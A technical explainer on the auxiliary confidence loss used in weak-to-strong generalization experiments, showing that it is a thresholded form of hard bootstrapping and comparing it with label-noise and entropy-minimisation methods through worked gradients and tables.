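# The auxiliary confidence loss in weak-to-strong training as thresholded hard bootstrapping

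## What problem was the confidence loss meant to solve?

The auxiliary confidence loss is a training objective for finetuning a large language model (training it further on a particular task) when the only labels available come from a smaller, less accurate model. Researchers at OpenAI introduced it in December 2023 in a study of weak-to-strong generalization, their term for a strong model becoming more accurate than the weak model whose flawed labels it was trained on. The loss differs from ordinary training only in that the strong model's own confident predictions supply part of the target.

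The motivation came from AI alignment, where developers steer language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and further training favours answers it scores highly. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when they can't, for instance when a model writes a million lines of code too complicated for any reviewer to follow. They had no superhuman model to test, so they built an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human and a large model for the superhuman system.

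### Three training runs and one number

Each experiment has three finetuning runs, all starting from base models in the GPT-4 family. These models had only general pretraining on text, and their pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude. The main tests used 22 public language datasets, which the researchers turned into two-class problems. For example, a multiple-choice science question becomes several question-answer pairs, each labeled 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers balanced the classes, so guessing scores 50%.

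The experiments in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" use three training runs. The first finetunes a small model, the weak supervisor, on the true labels of half a dataset. The supervisor's predictions on the other half are the weak labels. On the language tasks, a weak label f_w(x) is a probability, such as a 0.7 chance that example x belongs to class 1. The second run finetunes a larger model, the strong student, on the weak labels. The third finetunes a fresh copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the larger model can do the task with error-free training data.

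The ceiling run is only for measurement. In the situation the analogy represents, nobody has true labels, so using them during training would be cheating. However, Burns and colleagues checked true-label accuracy many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

They summarise the three accuracies in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

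PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as if it had trained on true labels. A side experiment on image classification gives convenient figures. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student was a linear classifier on top of a frozen vision network called DINO, which had never seen a class label in pretraining. It reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true ones:

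PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.415

So the student recovered about 42% of the gap. A second DINO network trained on the same weak labels was less accurate, at 60.7%, but had a higher PGR, about 0.58, because its ceiling was only 63.7%. PGR is a fraction of a gap, so it can't rank students with different ceilings, and when the gap is narrow, a point or two of accuracy changes it a lot. It is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor.

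### What training on a weak label rewards

Naive finetuning means training the student on the weak labels with plain cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Write f(x) for the student's probability that x belongs to class 1. The loss on that example is

CE = −[ f_w(x) · log f(x) + (1 − f_w(x)) · log(1 − f(x)) ]

When the label is a hard 0 or 1, one of the two terms drops out, but a soft label keeps both, and the loss is lowest where f(x) equals f_w(x). The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit (the raw score that a sigmoid function turns into a probability) is f(x) − f_w(x), so a training step on an example moves the student's probability towards the supervisor's, even if the student's was closer to the truth.

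Suppose the true class is 0, the supervisor gives class 1 a probability of 0.7, and the student initially gives it 0.1. The student's prediction is correct, but its loss against the supervisor's label is 1.64 (using natural logarithms). If the student moves to 0.7, it makes the same mistake as the supervisor, and its loss falls to 0.61, the lowest value possible with this label.

A student that matched the supervisor's probabilities on every input would also predict the same classes, so their accuracies would be equal and the PGR would be zero, however capable the student was. Burns and colleagues expect this outcome from naive finetuning on unlimited data. Any positive PGR from naive finetuning therefore comes from the student not fully minimising its training loss.

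In practice, students don't copy their supervisors completely. Training data are finite, the language experiments made only two passes over them, and students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting Burns and colleagues tested. Theorists disagree about what stops the copying. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations by what they assume: a student with more capacity than its teacher, a student under heavier or different regularisation, or a training run that stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. It also cites large distillation experiments in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even across a wide capability gap, which fits the unlimited-data argument.

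### The worry about copied mistakes

Burns and colleagues expected weak labels to bring out what the strong model had already learned, rather than teach it anything new. They reasoned that a model that can write complicated code should already have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The danger is that finetuning instead gets the model to predict what the supervisor would have said. Paul Christiano and colleagues had described this failure for human supervisors in theoretical work on alignment, under the name "human simulator".

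One of the 2023 experiments bears directly on whether strong models represent the right answer internally. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers used true labels to fit a logistic regression to the models' final-layer activations. This probe averaged 72% accuracy on untouched base models and 78% on models first finetuned on weak labels. The 78% was noticeably higher than the weakly trained models scored with their own outputs, and not far below the 82% from full finetuning on true labels. Finetuning on flawed labels had therefore made the true answer easier to read from the activations. The probe needs true labels, so it can't serve as a method where none exist, but the result is decent evidence that the activations held information about the right answer that the outputs didn't reflect.

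There is also evidence that students copy their supervisors' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right, so any agreement beyond that has to consist of shared mistakes. Under naive finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task the researchers tried (language, chess puzzles and reward modelling). Where the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then dropped before the student had seen the whole training set once.

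### Why these errors are hard to remove

Learning from partly wrong labels is an old problem in machine learning, known as label noise. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, classify label noise by what affects the chance of a wrong label. In the simplest case, every label is equally likely to be wrong. In the next, the chance depends on the true class, as when annotators mistake dogs for cats more often than for fish. In the hardest case, it also depends on the individual input, though most of the methods they surveyed assume it doesn't.

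Random label flips do little harm when every label is equally likely to flip, which *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) calls homogeneous noise. If input x belongs to class 1 with probability q, and each label flips with the same probability r, below one half, then the observed label is 1 with probability r + (1 − 2r)q. This is above one half exactly when q is. The most likely noisy label is therefore also the most likely true label, and with enough data the errors average out.

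A weak supervisor's errors are very different from random noise. The supervisor is a fixed function of its input, so it makes the same mistake every time it sees the same input. If it misunderstands a type of input, all its labels for that type may be wrong, and more labels from it would only show the student the same mistake in more detail. Burns and colleagues say that errors of this kind are much harder to deal with than uniform noise. In a small test on science questions, they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random flips, and students became much more accurate than their labels. When the errors came from a model that the student could simulate perfectly, the students barely improved on the labels.

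Image classifiers had shown the same pattern earlier. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) created artificial label noise by a method that closely resembles weak supervision. They trained a network on clean data, averaged its predictions over the whole run, and changed the labels of the examples where it gave a wrong class the highest average probability. Networks fitted these labels more easily than labels with the same amount of uniform noise, and reached a lower peak accuracy on clean test data. With uniform noise, networks tend to learn the general pattern first and memorise the errors later, and many robust training methods rely on that delay. The delay was much less pronounced with the new noise. They also checked a real dataset of a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels. If the errors had depended only on the true class, no network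 could have predicted the labels of unseen photographs with an error rate below about 38%. Their network's error rate was 16%, so it must have learned to predict the mistakes too.

The weak supervisor is meant to represent human annotators, whose errors don't seem any easier for networks to handle. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that, at equal noise levels, networks have more trouble with human labelling errors than with synthetic ones, because people make mistakes on images that are misleading.

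Burns and colleagues tried to filter out wrong labels by keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Chen and colleagues argue that even perfect filtering may cause problems. If errors cluster on hard inputs, the correctly labeled examples that remain are mostly easy ones, and the training set no longer resembles the task.

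There is also a theoretical limit on learning from noisy labels. For two-class problems with noise that depends on the input, Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved a worst-case lower bound on error proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that a learner needs either some clean data or strong assumptions in addition to noisy samples. Weak-to-strong training has no clean data, so it needs assumptions, and the natural one is that the student's pretraining already inclines it towards the correct answers. One recent method uses this assumption explicitly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on the weak-to-strong problem. One agent's method estimated how the teacher's error rate varied from example to example, then weighed each weak label against the strong model's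 own prediction. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for the best of four older methods tuned by hand. On a production-scale model, the gain was within random variation.

### The idea behind the loss

The confidence loss relies on the same assumption, but applies it much more crudely. It counts the student's own confident answer as part of the label, without modelling the supervisor's errors. This changes little when student and supervisor pick the same class, but when the student confidently disagrees, the target moves from the supervisor's answer towards the student's, so the student is trained less strongly to copy the supervisor. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that came with the paper, describes a method that encourages the student to be more confident, "including confidently disagreeing with the weak supervisor if necessary".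 With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The loss doesn't check whether the confident answer is correct. If pretraining has left the student confidently wrong about some kind of input, the loss will entrench that error as readily as it protects a correct answer. Reed, Lee and colleagues had trained image models on a similar mixture nine years before, and in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014) they warned that a learner too sceptical of its labels could end up as "a delusional agent".

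### Two methods called bootstrapping

The title of Reed and colleagues' paper includes the word "bootstrapping", which Burns and colleagues' 2023 paper uses in two senses. For Reed and colleagues, it means mixing a model's current predictions into its own training labels. As the model improves, its predictions become better labels, which improve the model further. This happens within one model and one training run. Burns and colleagues use the word in this sense when they call the confidence loss a "self-bootstrapping loss", a description that depends on rearranging the loss's formula.

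Elsewhere in the same paper, bootstrapping means passing labels up a chain of models. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which trains on those labels and then labels fresh data for the next, up to the largest. No model trains on its own predictions, and each training run uses plain cross-entropy. The hope is that several small steps lose less performance than one big one. The name "bootstrapping through intermediate models" would avoid confusion with hard bootstrapping. The paper's gains from "bootstrapping" on chess puzzles came from this chain, so they are not evidence for the confidence loss.

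## In what sense is the confidence loss hard bootstrapping?

The confidence loss trains the student on a weighted average of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. Reed and colleagues trained image networks on the same kind of average in 2014 and called the method hard bootstrapping. With a rounding threshold of 0.5 and a constant weight, the two-class formulas are identical term by term. Burns and colleagues reset the threshold for each batch and raised the weight over the early part of training, so their loss is hard bootstrapping with two additions. But the labels, networks and typical errors were very different in 2014, so the early results carry over only in part.

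### Soft and hard targets

Reed and colleagues took the idea from David Yarowsky's 1995 method for deciding which sense of an ambiguous word a text uses. That method builds a classifier from a few labelled examples, uses it to label more text, extracts new rules from the enlarged set, and repeats. Reed and colleagues moved this loop inside the loss function, computing new targets from the network's current predictions for every mini-batch (the small group of examples in one training step).

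Let t_k be the given label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Let q_k be the network's probability for class k, and β the label's share of the target. The loss for soft bootstrapping is

L_soft = −Σ_k [β t_k + (1 − β) q_k] · log q_k

Hard bootstrapping replaces the probabilities q_k with z_k, which is 1 for the network's most probable class and 0 for the rest:

L_hard = −Σ_k [β t_k + (1 − β) z_k] · log q_k

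(The 2014 paper prints both sums without the minus sign, as quantities to maximise.) Suppose the label on a photograph is "cat", but the network assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "dog", 0.2 to "cat" and 0.1 to "fox". With β = 0.8, the soft target is 0.84 cat, 0.14 dog and 0.02 fox. The hard target is 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog.

Soft and hard bootstrapping both compute the target by multiplying the network's logits by a number T and converting the results to probabilities. Soft bootstrapping uses T = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. As T grows, the top class's probability rises, and at T = ∞ it reaches 1, which gives hard bootstrapping. Reed and colleagues call T a temperature, although a temperature normally divides the logits, so that high values flatten the probabilities. They tried only T = 1 and T = ∞ and suggested that other values might be worth exploring.

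The version closest to the confidence loss comes from their work on object detection. They used a network called MultiBox, which proposes locations in an image and gives each one a score c_k between 0 and 1 for whether it contains an object. Each location is therefore a separate yes-or-no question. The annotators hadn't marked every object, so some locations labelled 0 did contain one. Plain cross-entropy penalises the network heavily for finding these. To lower its loss, the network has to learn to distinguish marked objects from unmarked ones of the same kind, which is the opposite of what a detector should do. The hard bootstrapping loss for this problem is

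L = −Σ_k { [β t_k + (1 − β) h_k] · log c_k + [β (1 − t_k) + (1 − β)(1 − h_k)] · log(1 − c_k) }

where h_k is 1 if c_k is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. So hard bootstrapping already had a threshold in 2014, with a fixed value.

### What bootstrapping gained in 2014

The cleanest test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Reed and colleagues applied a fixed scrambling of the ten digit labels to each training label with a probability that they varied. Hard bootstrapping worked best with a label share of 0.8, which is a mixing weight of 0.2, so the network supplied 20% of the target. Soft bootstrapping worked best with a label share of 0.95, so the network supplied 5%. Hard bootstrapping did nearly as well as their more elaborate method, which learned the scrambling pattern explicitly. Soft bootstrapping helped somewhat when many labels were wrong, but overall it was only slightly better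 than plain training.

They found the same order on the Toronto Faces Database, in which 4,178 images are labelled with one of seven emotions. Accuracy was 85.3% with plain training, 85.6% with soft bootstrapping and 86.8% with hard bootstrapping. The gains were much larger in person detection. Average precision, which summarises how many detections are right and how many people the network finds, was 30.9% with plain training, 43.6% with soft bootstrapping and 44.6% with hard bootstrapping. On a broader detection task with 200 categories, hard bootstrapping raised mean average precision only from 39.8% to 40.3%.

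The large gain in person detection came on a task where the label errors were missing annotations. An older method for the same problem, which left the four most confident locations out of the loss, reached 44.1%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from no longer penalizing the network for confident detections, and hard bootstrapping was one of several ways to do that. On MNIST, the chance and direction of an error depended only on the true digit, unlike a weak supervisor's errors, and none of the 2014 experiments used labels from another model. The 2014 experiments are decent evidence that hard targets work better than soft ones, but little evidence of how much a language model should gain.

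### From two losses to one target

Burns and colleagues write the confidence loss as a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

L_conf = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here α is the mixing weight, and f(x) and f_w(x) are the student's probability and the weak label, as before. The hardened prediction f̂_t(x) is 1 if f(x) is above the threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The first term is the naive finetuning loss. The second term gets smaller as f(x) approaches the student's own hardened prediction.

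In this form, the loss looks like two objectives in competition. A few lines of algebra turn it into a single cross-entropy with a different label. Leave out the (x) for brevity and write both cross-entropies in full:

L_conf = −(1 − α) · [f_w log f + (1 − f_w) log(1 − f)] − α · [f̂ log f + (1 − f̂) log(1 − f)]

Collect everything that multiplies log f, and everything that multiplies log(1 − f):

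L_conf = −[(1 − α) f_w + α f̂] · log f − [(1 − α)(1 − f_w) + α (1 − f̂)] · log(1 − f)

Call the first bracket y. The second bracket is then 1 − y, because the weights 1 − α and α add up to 1. So

L_conf = −[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)] = CE(f, y), with y = (1 − α) f_w + α f̂

This works because cross-entropy is linear in its target. The target only multiplies the logarithms, so averaging two losses gives the same result as computing one loss with the average of their targets.

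In the earlier example, the weak label is 0.7, the student predicts 0.1 and the true class is 0. With α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, the hardened prediction is 0. The student's cross-entropy is 1.643 against the weak label and 0.105 against the hardened prediction, which average to 0.874. The mixed target is 0.5 · 0.7 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.35, and the student's cross-entropy against it is also 0.874.

The line with the two brackets is identical to Reed and colleagues' detection loss for a single location when their score c_k is f, their label t_k is f_w, their label share β is 1 − α, and the threshold is 0.5.

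Burns and colleagues point out this rewriting themselves, and relate the result to Reed and colleagues' work and to a 2019 refinement of it. The open-source research group EleutherAI gives the same two lines in a later post about its own weak-to-strong experiments. The code that Burns and colleagues released builds the mixed target first and then takes one cross-entropy, instead of computing two losses.

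### A separate weight for each example

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues refined bootstrapping in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019). They objected to giving the network's prediction the same small weight for every example. If the prediction supplies only 20% of the target and the label is a hard 1, the mixed target can't fall below 0.8, so it always favors the given label, however confident the network is in a different answer. A larger constant weight would weaken correct labels as much as wrong ones.

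Their solution was to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, and to use that probability as the weight. They relied on the delay before networks memorise random errors, during which the wrongly labelled examples have higher losses. The procedure has three steps:

1. After each pass over the data, compute the plain cross-entropy of every example and rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1.
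2. Fit a mixture of two beta distributions (flexible curves on that interval) to the losses, one for the low-loss group and one for the high-loss group.
3. For each example, compute the probability that its loss came from the high-loss group. That probability is the network's share of the target for this example.

If the probability is 0.9, the target is one tenth the label and nine tenths the network's top class. If it is 0.02, the target is almost entirely the label.

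They compared a separate weight for each example with a constant weight on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing 80% of the training labels with random ones. At the end of training, accuracy was 25.3% with plain cross-entropy, 25.7% with hard bootstrapping at a constant weight of 0.2, and 64.2% with separate weights. The separate weights slightly lowered accuracy when no labels were wrong (92.9% against 93.7%). The separate weights also needed hard targets to work well, since accuracy at 80% noise was only 27.8% when the targets used the network's probabilities instead of its top class.

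The confidence loss uses a mixing weight that changes over time but, unlike Arazo and colleagues' weights, is the same for every example at any given moment. There is good reason to doubt that their weights would transfer to weak-to-strong training. They also tested their method on Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, which they describe as concentrated among visually similar classes. A pretrained network easily fitted the wrong labels within one pass over the data, which limited their noise model. They attributed this to the structured errors and the small learning rate. A strong student is also a pretrained network, and its supervisor's errors have structure too.

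Another part of their method does have a counterpart in the confidence loss. When most labels are wrong, most of the target comes from the network itself, so it can get a low loss by predicting the same class for everything. To prevent this, Arazo and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the network's average prediction in each mini-batch close to an even spread over the classes. Burns and colleagues make a similar assumption in the hardening step, where they choose the threshold so that exactly half of each batch lies above it.

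### The two losses side by side

The table compares hard bootstrapping in 2014 with the confidence loss in 2023.

| | Hard bootstrapping (Reed and colleagues) | Confidence loss (Burns and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | Dataset annotations, artificially scrambled (digits), subjective (emotions) or incomplete (detection) | Predictions of a smaller model finetuned on true labels |
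| Softness of the label | Hard: 0 or 1 | Soft: a probability between 0 and 1 |
| Hardening rule | Most probable class; in detection, a score above 0.5 | Probability above a threshold that half of the batch exceeds |
| Network's share of the target | 0.2 on MNIST | At most 0.75 for the largest students, 0.5 for the others |
| Schedule of that share | Constant | Linear rise from 0 over the first 20% of training |
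| Starting point | For digits and emotions, a network already trained on the given labels | A pretrained language model that hasn't yet seen the weak labels |

A soft weak label makes it easier for the student's prediction to change which answer the target favors. Suppose the mixing weight is 0.2 and the student's hardened prediction is 0. With a hard label of 1, the target is 0.8, which still favors the label's answer. With a hesitant weak label of 0.55, the target is 0.44, which favors the student's. Soft labels therefore adjust the balance for each example, somewhat as Arazo and colleagues' weights do, but according to the supervisor's confidence rather than an estimate of whether the label is wrong. This helps only if the supervisor is less confident when it's wrong. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning that the supervisor's probabilities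 roughly matched how often it was right.

The 2023 weights are also two and a half to nearly four times the best value on MNIST. The earlier experiments are not evidence for weights that large.

The difference in starting points affects how reliable the network's own predictions are when they first enter the target. Reed and colleagues began with ordinary training on the noisy labels, a stage they compared to the seed rules in Yarowsky's method, and added bootstrapping afterwards. They could also bootstrap from scratch, but the first stage let them give the label a larger share of the target and reach a good result sooner. The drawback is that the network has already learned some wrong labels by the time its predictions enter the target.

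The strong student has the opposite problem. It hasn't copied any of the supervisor's mistakes yet, but it hasn't learned the task format either. Burns and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with a two-class one and initialised it with the weights for the tokens "0" and "1". The student's answers at the first training step may therefore be a poor guide to what it knows.

Whether self-training helps can depend on how good the initial classifier is. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020), which Burns and colleagues cite in support of self-training, digit classifiers trained on one kind of image were then trained on unlabelled images of another kind, with a loss that rewarded confident predictions. Accuracy on the new images rose by 9% when the initial classifier was good and fell when it was bad.

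Reed and colleagues suggested varying the label share over time as a direction for future work. The warm-up in the confidence loss is a simple version of this. The student learns mostly from the weak labels at first, and its own predictions gain weight as they become more meaningful. Arazo and colleagues used a cruder schedule in their longest runs, starting bootstrapping only at epoch 105 of 300.

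Burns and colleagues warn in the documentation that their public code for the loss differs from the paper. The code sets the fraction of each batch above the threshold to the average weak label, while the paper uses exactly half. With the code's default settings, the student's share climbs to a tenth of its maximum over the first tenth of training and then jumps to the full value, instead of rising linearly all the way.

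### Is it entropy minimisation?

Burns and colleagues also call their loss closely related to conditional entropy minimisation, a method that Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio introduced in the mid-2000s for learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples. The entropy of a two-class prediction is

H(f) = −f log f − (1 − f) log(1 − f)

The entropy of a binary prediction f is highest at f = 0.5, where the model is completely unsure, and falls to zero at f = 0 and f = 1. Adding this entropy to the loss pushes the model towards confident predictions, even on examples without labels.

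Reed and colleagues state that soft bootstrapping is equivalent to this penalty, and EleutherAI makes the same claim about a confidence loss with unhardened predictions. The argument is short. If the student's own probability serves as the target, the second cross-entropy is CE(f, f), and by definition that is H(f). The loss becomes

(1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · H(f)

This is correct about the value of the loss, but training depends on the gradient, which depends on whether the target is treated as a constant. In CE(f, f), the student's probability appears twice, as the prediction and as the target. A program can differentiate both, or hold the target fixed and differentiate only the prediction.

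Consider the fixed target first. As in naive finetuning, the gradient with respect to the student's logit is the prediction minus the target. With y = (1 − α) f_w + α f, that is

f − y = f − (1 − α) f_w − α f = (1 − α)(f − f_w)

The student's term adds nothing to the gradient, because the difference between a prediction and itself is zero. The gradient is therefore that of naive finetuning multiplied by 1 − α. At α = 0.5, this is like halving the learning rate. Adam, a common optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, mostly cancels this effect. The student still ends up at f = f_w if it trains for long enough.

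When gradients do flow through the target, the extra term has an effect. Write z for the student's logit, log(f / (1 − f)). The derivative of the entropy with respect to z is −z · f(1 − f), so the full gradient is

(1 − α)(f − f_w) − α · z · f(1 − f)

A training step moves against the gradient, so the entropy term pushes f up when f is above 0.5, where z is positive, and down when f is below 0.5. This is real entropy minimisation, and soft bootstrapping is equivalent to it only in this case.

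The distinction appears in the literature on semi-supervised learning. Sohn, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Semi-Supervised Learning Framework for Object Detection*, put about ten methods into a common formula, with a prediction and a target for each. They note that entropy minimisation is, to their knowledge, the only one that sends gradients through the target. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) describes entropy minimisation as similar to training on soft labels from a teacher, except that the teacher and student are the same network. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* proves an exact equivalence for one variant of training on self-made labels, which goes through the same sequence of parameters as entropy minimisation.

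It isn't obvious whether Reed and colleagues let gradients flow through the targets in soft bootstrapping. They describe generating new targets for each batch, which sounds like a fixed target, but their claim of equivalence requires gradients to flow. They knew that a fixed copy of the prediction has no effect, since they remark that the older trick of ignoring the four most confident locations amounts to replacing those targets with the predictions, which gives no gradient. The results suggest that gradients did flow, at least in person detection, because a fixed target would only rescale plain cross-entropy, and that would hardly raise average precision from 30.9% to 43.6%.

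That older trick also shows that a fixed soft target is useful when it affects some labels more than others. The trick was applied only at some locations, so it removed the influence of the labels there. A weight that varies between examples can do this by degrees, because a fixed soft target scales down each label's gradient according to that example's weight. The confidence loss uses the same weight for every example in a batch, so it doesn't select between labels in this way.

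The gradient is exactly zero only if the target and the prediction come from the same calculation. If the target came from an earlier copy of the student, the term would pull the student back towards its earlier predictions. If it came from a slightly altered input, the term would reward consistent predictions across the two inputs, as many semi-supervised methods do. The public weak-to-strong code computes the target from the same outputs as the loss and switches off dropout, a source of random variation between passes, so neither case applies.

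### What hardening changes

The hardened prediction f̂ is a step function of the student's probability f, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold. The gradient of the student's term is therefore f − f̂ whether the program blocks gradients through the target (as the public code does) or lets them flow. This gradient isn't zero, because f̂ is 0 or 1 and f lies in between.

Together with the weak label, the full gradient of the confidence loss is

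(1 − α)(f − f_w) + α (f − f̂)

The next table shows how strongly the student's term alone pushes towards class 1, before multiplying by α. The threshold is 0.5.

| Student's probability for class 1 | Soft target, held fixed | Soft target, gradients flow (entropy penalty) | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.82 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

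Reed and colleagues' parameter T connects the two fixed-target columns. The push for a given T is σ(Tz) − σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function. It is zero at T = 1. For a student at 0.60, it's about 0.09 at T = 2 and 0.28 at T = 5, and it approaches 0.40 as T grows. So for T ≥ 1, the student's predictions have no influence only at T = 1, which is soft bootstrapping with a fixed target.

The choice can decide which class the student ends up with. Go back to the example with a weak label of 0.7, a student at 0.1 and a mixing weight of 0.5, and follow this one example until the gradient is zero:

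- With a soft target held fixed, the student moves to 0.70 and copies the supervisor's mistake, as in naive finetuning.
- With an entropy penalty, it moves to about 0.90. The weak label first drags it across 0.5, and from there the penalty makes it more confident in the wrong class.
- With a hardened target, it moves to 0.35 and stays there. It's less sure than before but still predicts the right class.

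The entropy penalty doesn't always fail this way. With a mixing weight of 0.75, it would hold the student at about 0.10. In a real network, examples share parameters, so their predictions don't move independently. But the calculation shows that near 0.5 the entropy penalty is too weak to counteract the label, while the hardened target pushes hardest there. In the finetuning experiments, Burns and colleagues found that an entropy loss generally performed worse than the confidence loss.

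The strong push near 0.5 can harm training. With a threshold of 0.5, the cross-entropy between a prediction and its own hardened value is −log max(f, 1 − f), called min-entropy. *Segmentation with mixed supervision* (2021) compares it with ordinary entropy as a loss for unlabelled pixels in image segmentation, and finds ordinary entropy better. It suggests that min-entropy reinforces guesses the model is unsure about, which can cause errors early in training that the model never recovers from. Those pixels had no labels, whereas in bootstrapping the given label is still part of every target. This may be part of why Reed and colleagues and Arazo and colleagues both found hard targets better.

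Arazo and colleagues found that training with hard targets was unstable when very many labels were wrong, so they moved gradually from soft to hard targets during training. This raised their best accuracy from 56.7% to 69.1% with 90% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, but lowered it by about a point with 80% randomised. The warm-up in the confidence loss also protects against early mistakes, but it does so by giving the student's answer a low weight early in training, while the answer itself is hard from the start.

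A more common safeguard is to ignore uncertain predictions. In pseudo-labelling, which trains a model on its own hard labels for unlabelled data, an example counts only if the model's top probability exceeds a cut-off, such as the 0.9 that Sohn and colleagues used for object detection. The threshold in the confidence loss instead decides whether an example is labelled 0 or 1, and it never leaves one out. The student's answer enters the target with the same weight whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

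Because that threshold moves, the hardened prediction isn't always the class the student considers more likely. Suppose the batch threshold is 0.4 and the student gives an example a probability of 0.45 for class 1. Class 0 is more likely, but the hardened prediction is 1. The extra term then pushes the probability up past 0.5, so at first it makes the student less certain. The confidence loss combines the weak label with hard bootstrapping in the strict sense, which uses the model's top class, only when the probability is above both 0.5 and the threshold or below both. The extra term is also a min-entropy penalty only under that condition.

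## What do the mixing weight, the warm-up and the adaptive threshold each do?

The mixing weight determines whether a weak label can still change the student's answer to an example. A single label generally can't once the weight passes one half, so the warm-up provides a short period at the start of training when labels can. The adaptive threshold determines which answer counts as the student's.

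### The push on one example

For a single example, write p for the student's probability of class 1, w for the weak label and h for the hardened prediction. The loss L is the cross-entropy of p against the mixed target y = (1 − α)w + αh. With y held constant, its derivative with respect to p is

dL/dp = (p − y) / (p(1 − p))

The student gets p by applying the sigmoid function to its logit z, and the slope of the sigmoid is dp/dz = p(1 − p). The chain rule multiplies the two derivatives, and p(1 − p) cancels:

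dL/dz = p − y = p − [(1 − α)w + αh]

The student's probability therefore rises when the target is above it and falls when the target is below it.

If the weak label is 0.2 and the student's output is 0.6, the two models predict different classes, and a cut-off of 0.5 hardens the student's prediction to 1.

| Mixing weight | Target | Gradient | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive finetuning) | 0.20 | 0.40 | falls |
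| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.24 | falls |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | stays |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.20 | rises |

With a mixing weight of 0.2, which Reed and colleagues found best for hard bootstrapping on digits, the student still moves towards the label, class 0, but 40% less strongly. At 0.75 it moves towards class 1, because its own prediction outweighs the label.

The student's prediction affects the target only through which side of the cut-off it falls on. A student at 0.9 would get the same target of 0.80, so training would make it slightly less confident.

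### When a label can still change the answer

The direction of one step doesn't settle where the student ends up, because h can change on the way. Keep the cut-off at 0.5 for now, and follow the example until the gradient is zero. There are two places where it might stop:

- above the cut-off, where h = 1, at (1 − α)w + α
- below the cut-off, where h = 0, at (1 − α)w

Each is a real stopping point only if it lies on the side of 0.5 that its value of h assumes.

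With a mixing weight of 0.2 and a weak label of 0.2, the upper candidate is 0.36. The student can't settle there because 0.36 is below 0.5. Its prediction falls from 0.6, and when it crosses 0.5, the hardened prediction flips to 0 and the target drops from 0.36 to 0.16. The student settles at 0.16, slightly more confident in class 0 than the supervisor. With a mixing weight of 0.75, the upper candidate is 0.80, and the student stays in class 1.

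A student in class 1 keeps its answer if (1 − α)w + α is above one half. When the label is a firm 0, this expression is just α. So below one half a firm label always pulls the student back to its own class, and above one half it never does. The same argument with the classes swapped covers a firm label of 1. Hesitant labels lose their hold sooner:

| Mixing weight | Weak labels that can't change the student's class, whichever class that is |
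|---|---|
| 0 | none, except exactly 0.5 |
| 0.2 | between 0.375 and 0.625 |
| 0.4 | between 0.17 and 0.83 |
| 0.5 | all except a firm 0 or 1 |
| 0.75 | all |

Burns and colleagues used a maximum weight of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. This difference has a large effect when the student disagrees with a confident supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gives class 1 a probability of 0.05, but the student predicts class 1. With a weight of 0.75, the student's probability for class 1 settles at about 0.76. With a weight of 0.5, it settles at 0.525, so the student barely keeps its answer and almost any other influence could reverse it. The higher weight makes sense if larger students are more often right when they disagree. However, the researchers didn't include GPT-4 when they tuned the weight.

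This analysis leaves out something important by treating each example as if it had its own separate probability. If that were true, at a weight above one half the labels could never correct any of the student's answers, and further training would change only the student's confidence.

In a real network, all examples share parameters, so a step on one changes the predictions for others. To a first approximation, the change in example j's logit after a small step is

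Δz_j = −η Σ_i K_ji (p_i − y_i)

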